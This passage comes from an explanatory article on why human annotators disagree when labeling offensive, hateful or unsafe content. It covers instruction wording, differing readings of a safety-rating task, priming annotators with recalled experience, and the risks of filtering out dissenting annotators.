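| Ambiguity, such as sarcasm | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Missing information | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Carelessness | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Subjectivity covers swearing, threats and personal bias. The linguist did not know the annotators' views, and inferred personal bias when a tweet was about a divisive topic such as politics or covid-19. The 66% is therefore the share of tweets that look like matters of opinion, whether or not opinions caused the disagreement. About 40% of the tweets had more than one possible reason for disagreement. A second linguist's labels for 200 tweets agreed only moderately with the first's (kappa 0.59).

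The low figure for carelessness may also understate the problem. The dataset's creators had already excluded low-quality workers, and the linguist could recognise carelessness only when a label was absurd, because a careless answer on a debatable tweet looks like an opinion. Abercrombie and colleagues took their offensive tweets from this same dataset, and their annotators changed a quarter of their answers.

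They also tested whether expert opinion matches repeat labels on why people disagree about an item. They call an item subjective if people disagree with each other but each repeat their own answer, and ambiguous or difficult if people also contradict themselves. Two researchers independently sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their agreement on the offensive tweets was low (kappa 0.26), and across all four tasks their categories were not significantly related to how often annotators agreed with each other or with themselves. With 16 annotators, the test could have missed a moderate relation, but reading an item does not seem to be a reliable way to find out why people disagree about it.

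### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

Some disagreement comes from the instructions. When a tweet lacks context, annotators have to imagine it, and they may imagine it differently. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) classifies this as a fault of the task description, which could have specified what to assume.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views, as a survey does. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply a single view set out in guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive instructions, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Many dataset builders choose neither, so nobody can tell whether their labels record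 opinions or attempts to follow a rule.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

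The detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, even though all groups labeled the same tweets and annotators were assigned to instructions at random. A post can therefore be hard to label under one set of instructions and easy under another. Agreement and kappa together imply that the rarer answer made up about 17% of labels with the guidelines and 20% without them, so the guidelines didn't simply lead everyone to give the same answer to every tweet. The short definition made no difference, and annotators who received it tended to disagree about the same tweets as those who gave personal opinions.

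Guidelines this effective also limit how far groups can differ. Suppose half of the annotators are liberal, half are conservative, and politics explains all of the disagreement. The typical gap between the two groups on a tweet would be about 72 percentage points when annotators are asked for their personal opinions, and 35 when they are given the guidelines. The experiment did not compare groups, so it doesn't show how much any actual gap would shrink. In D3CODE, regional differences were somewhat smaller among annotators who saw a definition of extremely offensive language. Röttger and colleagues also cite a study in which targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

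Guidelines can narrow the gap in the labels without bringing people's views closer together, because annotators apply the views of whoever wrote the guidelines instead of their own. Röttger and colleagues warn that minority views may disappear if the people who hold them don't help write the guidelines.

### Different readings of the same task

Annotators given the same instructions can still follow different rules. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to recover these rules from the safety labels in DICES-350. A language model listed features of each conversation, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. A program then looked for combinations of features that led each annotator to answer "unsafe", and compared them with the combinations that fitted the experts' labels.

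Some annotators answered "unsafe" when the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had replied safely. They had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle the matter. The analysis included the 19 annotators whom the builders of DICES had removed, so it may overstate how common misunderstandings are in the published labels.

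A misunderstanding could produce a group difference in labels without any difference in values. In an invented example, annotators are asked to judge only the chatbot's replies in conversations where the user is abusive and the chatbot is polite. Those who follow the instruction call 20% of the conversations unsafe, while those who mistakenly judge the whole exchange call 80% unsafe. If 10% of older annotators and 30% of younger ones make this mistake, the older group will call 26% of the conversations unsafe and the younger group 38%. Younger people would appear stricter about safety in a regression, but a clearer instruction would remove the gap.

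Oesterling and colleagues also looked for rules that distinguish demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claims that the earth is flat, and the chatbot answers warmly and changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues interpret such differences as differences in values. However, they compared the majority vote in each group, and a slightly stricter group will have an "unsafe" majority on more conversations even if both groups object to the same things. They also did not repeat the search with randomly formed groups, so some of the rules may have arisen by chance.

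### Recalling experience before labelling

What annotators do before labelling can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) recruited 104 people to rate the harm of veiled statements about immigration, religion or gender from 1 to 5. For each topic, half of the annotators had relevant experience, for example as migrants or members of a minority religion. Before labelling, 60 of the annotators read a short story about a dispute on the topic and discussed their own connection to it with a chatbot. They could consult the chatbot's summary of their experience while they labelled. The other 44 started labelling straight away.

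| Measure | After recalling experience | Without recalling it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Average entropy of ratings per item | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 |

Recalling experience raised the harm ratings and made people disagree more. Munir and colleagues had recruited annotators with and without relevant experience, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly, so recalling experience had a clearer effect than having it. They conclude that someone's background influences labels mainly when it is on their mind. If so, a trait recorded on a form could have little effect in one study and a larger one in another, even with the same people and items.

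The average harm rating for the statements about gender hardly changed, but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so annotators seem to have moved in opposite directions.

The annotators in the first group may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm. Munir and colleagues reply that this would have increased agreement. But if only some annotators guessed this, both the average rating and the disagreement would rise. The p-value for the harm ratings is 0.029 without correction for multiple tests. The 30 statements were also written to divide people by experience, so the effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller.

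### Removing unreliable annotators

Dataset builders often remove annotators who disagree too much with the rest, but some of those removed may be careful dissenters. Suppose most of a large panel share one view, a few careful dissenters take the opposite view on 30% of items, and a few others click at random. Both the majority and the dissenters give their settled answer 90% of the time.

| Annotators | Agreement with the majority label | Agreement with their own earlier label |
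|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority view | 90% | 82% |
| Careful, minority view | 66% | 82% |
| Random clickers | 50% | 50% |

If a dataset builder requires annotators to agree with the majority on at least 70% of items, the filter will remove dissenters along with people who click at random. The remaining labels will show higher agreement and a smaller group difference only because those annotators are gone. Asking annotators to label some items again is a much better way to tell dissenters from random clickers.

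Repeat labels won't reveal an annotator who gives every item the same label, because that annotator is perfectly consistent, so builders also need some items with obvious answers. Annotators who misread the task may misread it the same way next time, and only clearer instructions or asking for their reasons will distinguish them from annotators who understood the task and disagree.

Removing inconsistent annotators also does little to reduce ordinary occasion noise. The most consistent of Abercrombie and colleagues' 16 annotators repeated 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. With 200 items each, chance alone would produce a good part of that range. Nearly all the annotators were inconsistent to a similar degree, so excluding the worst few would have left most of the noise in the data.
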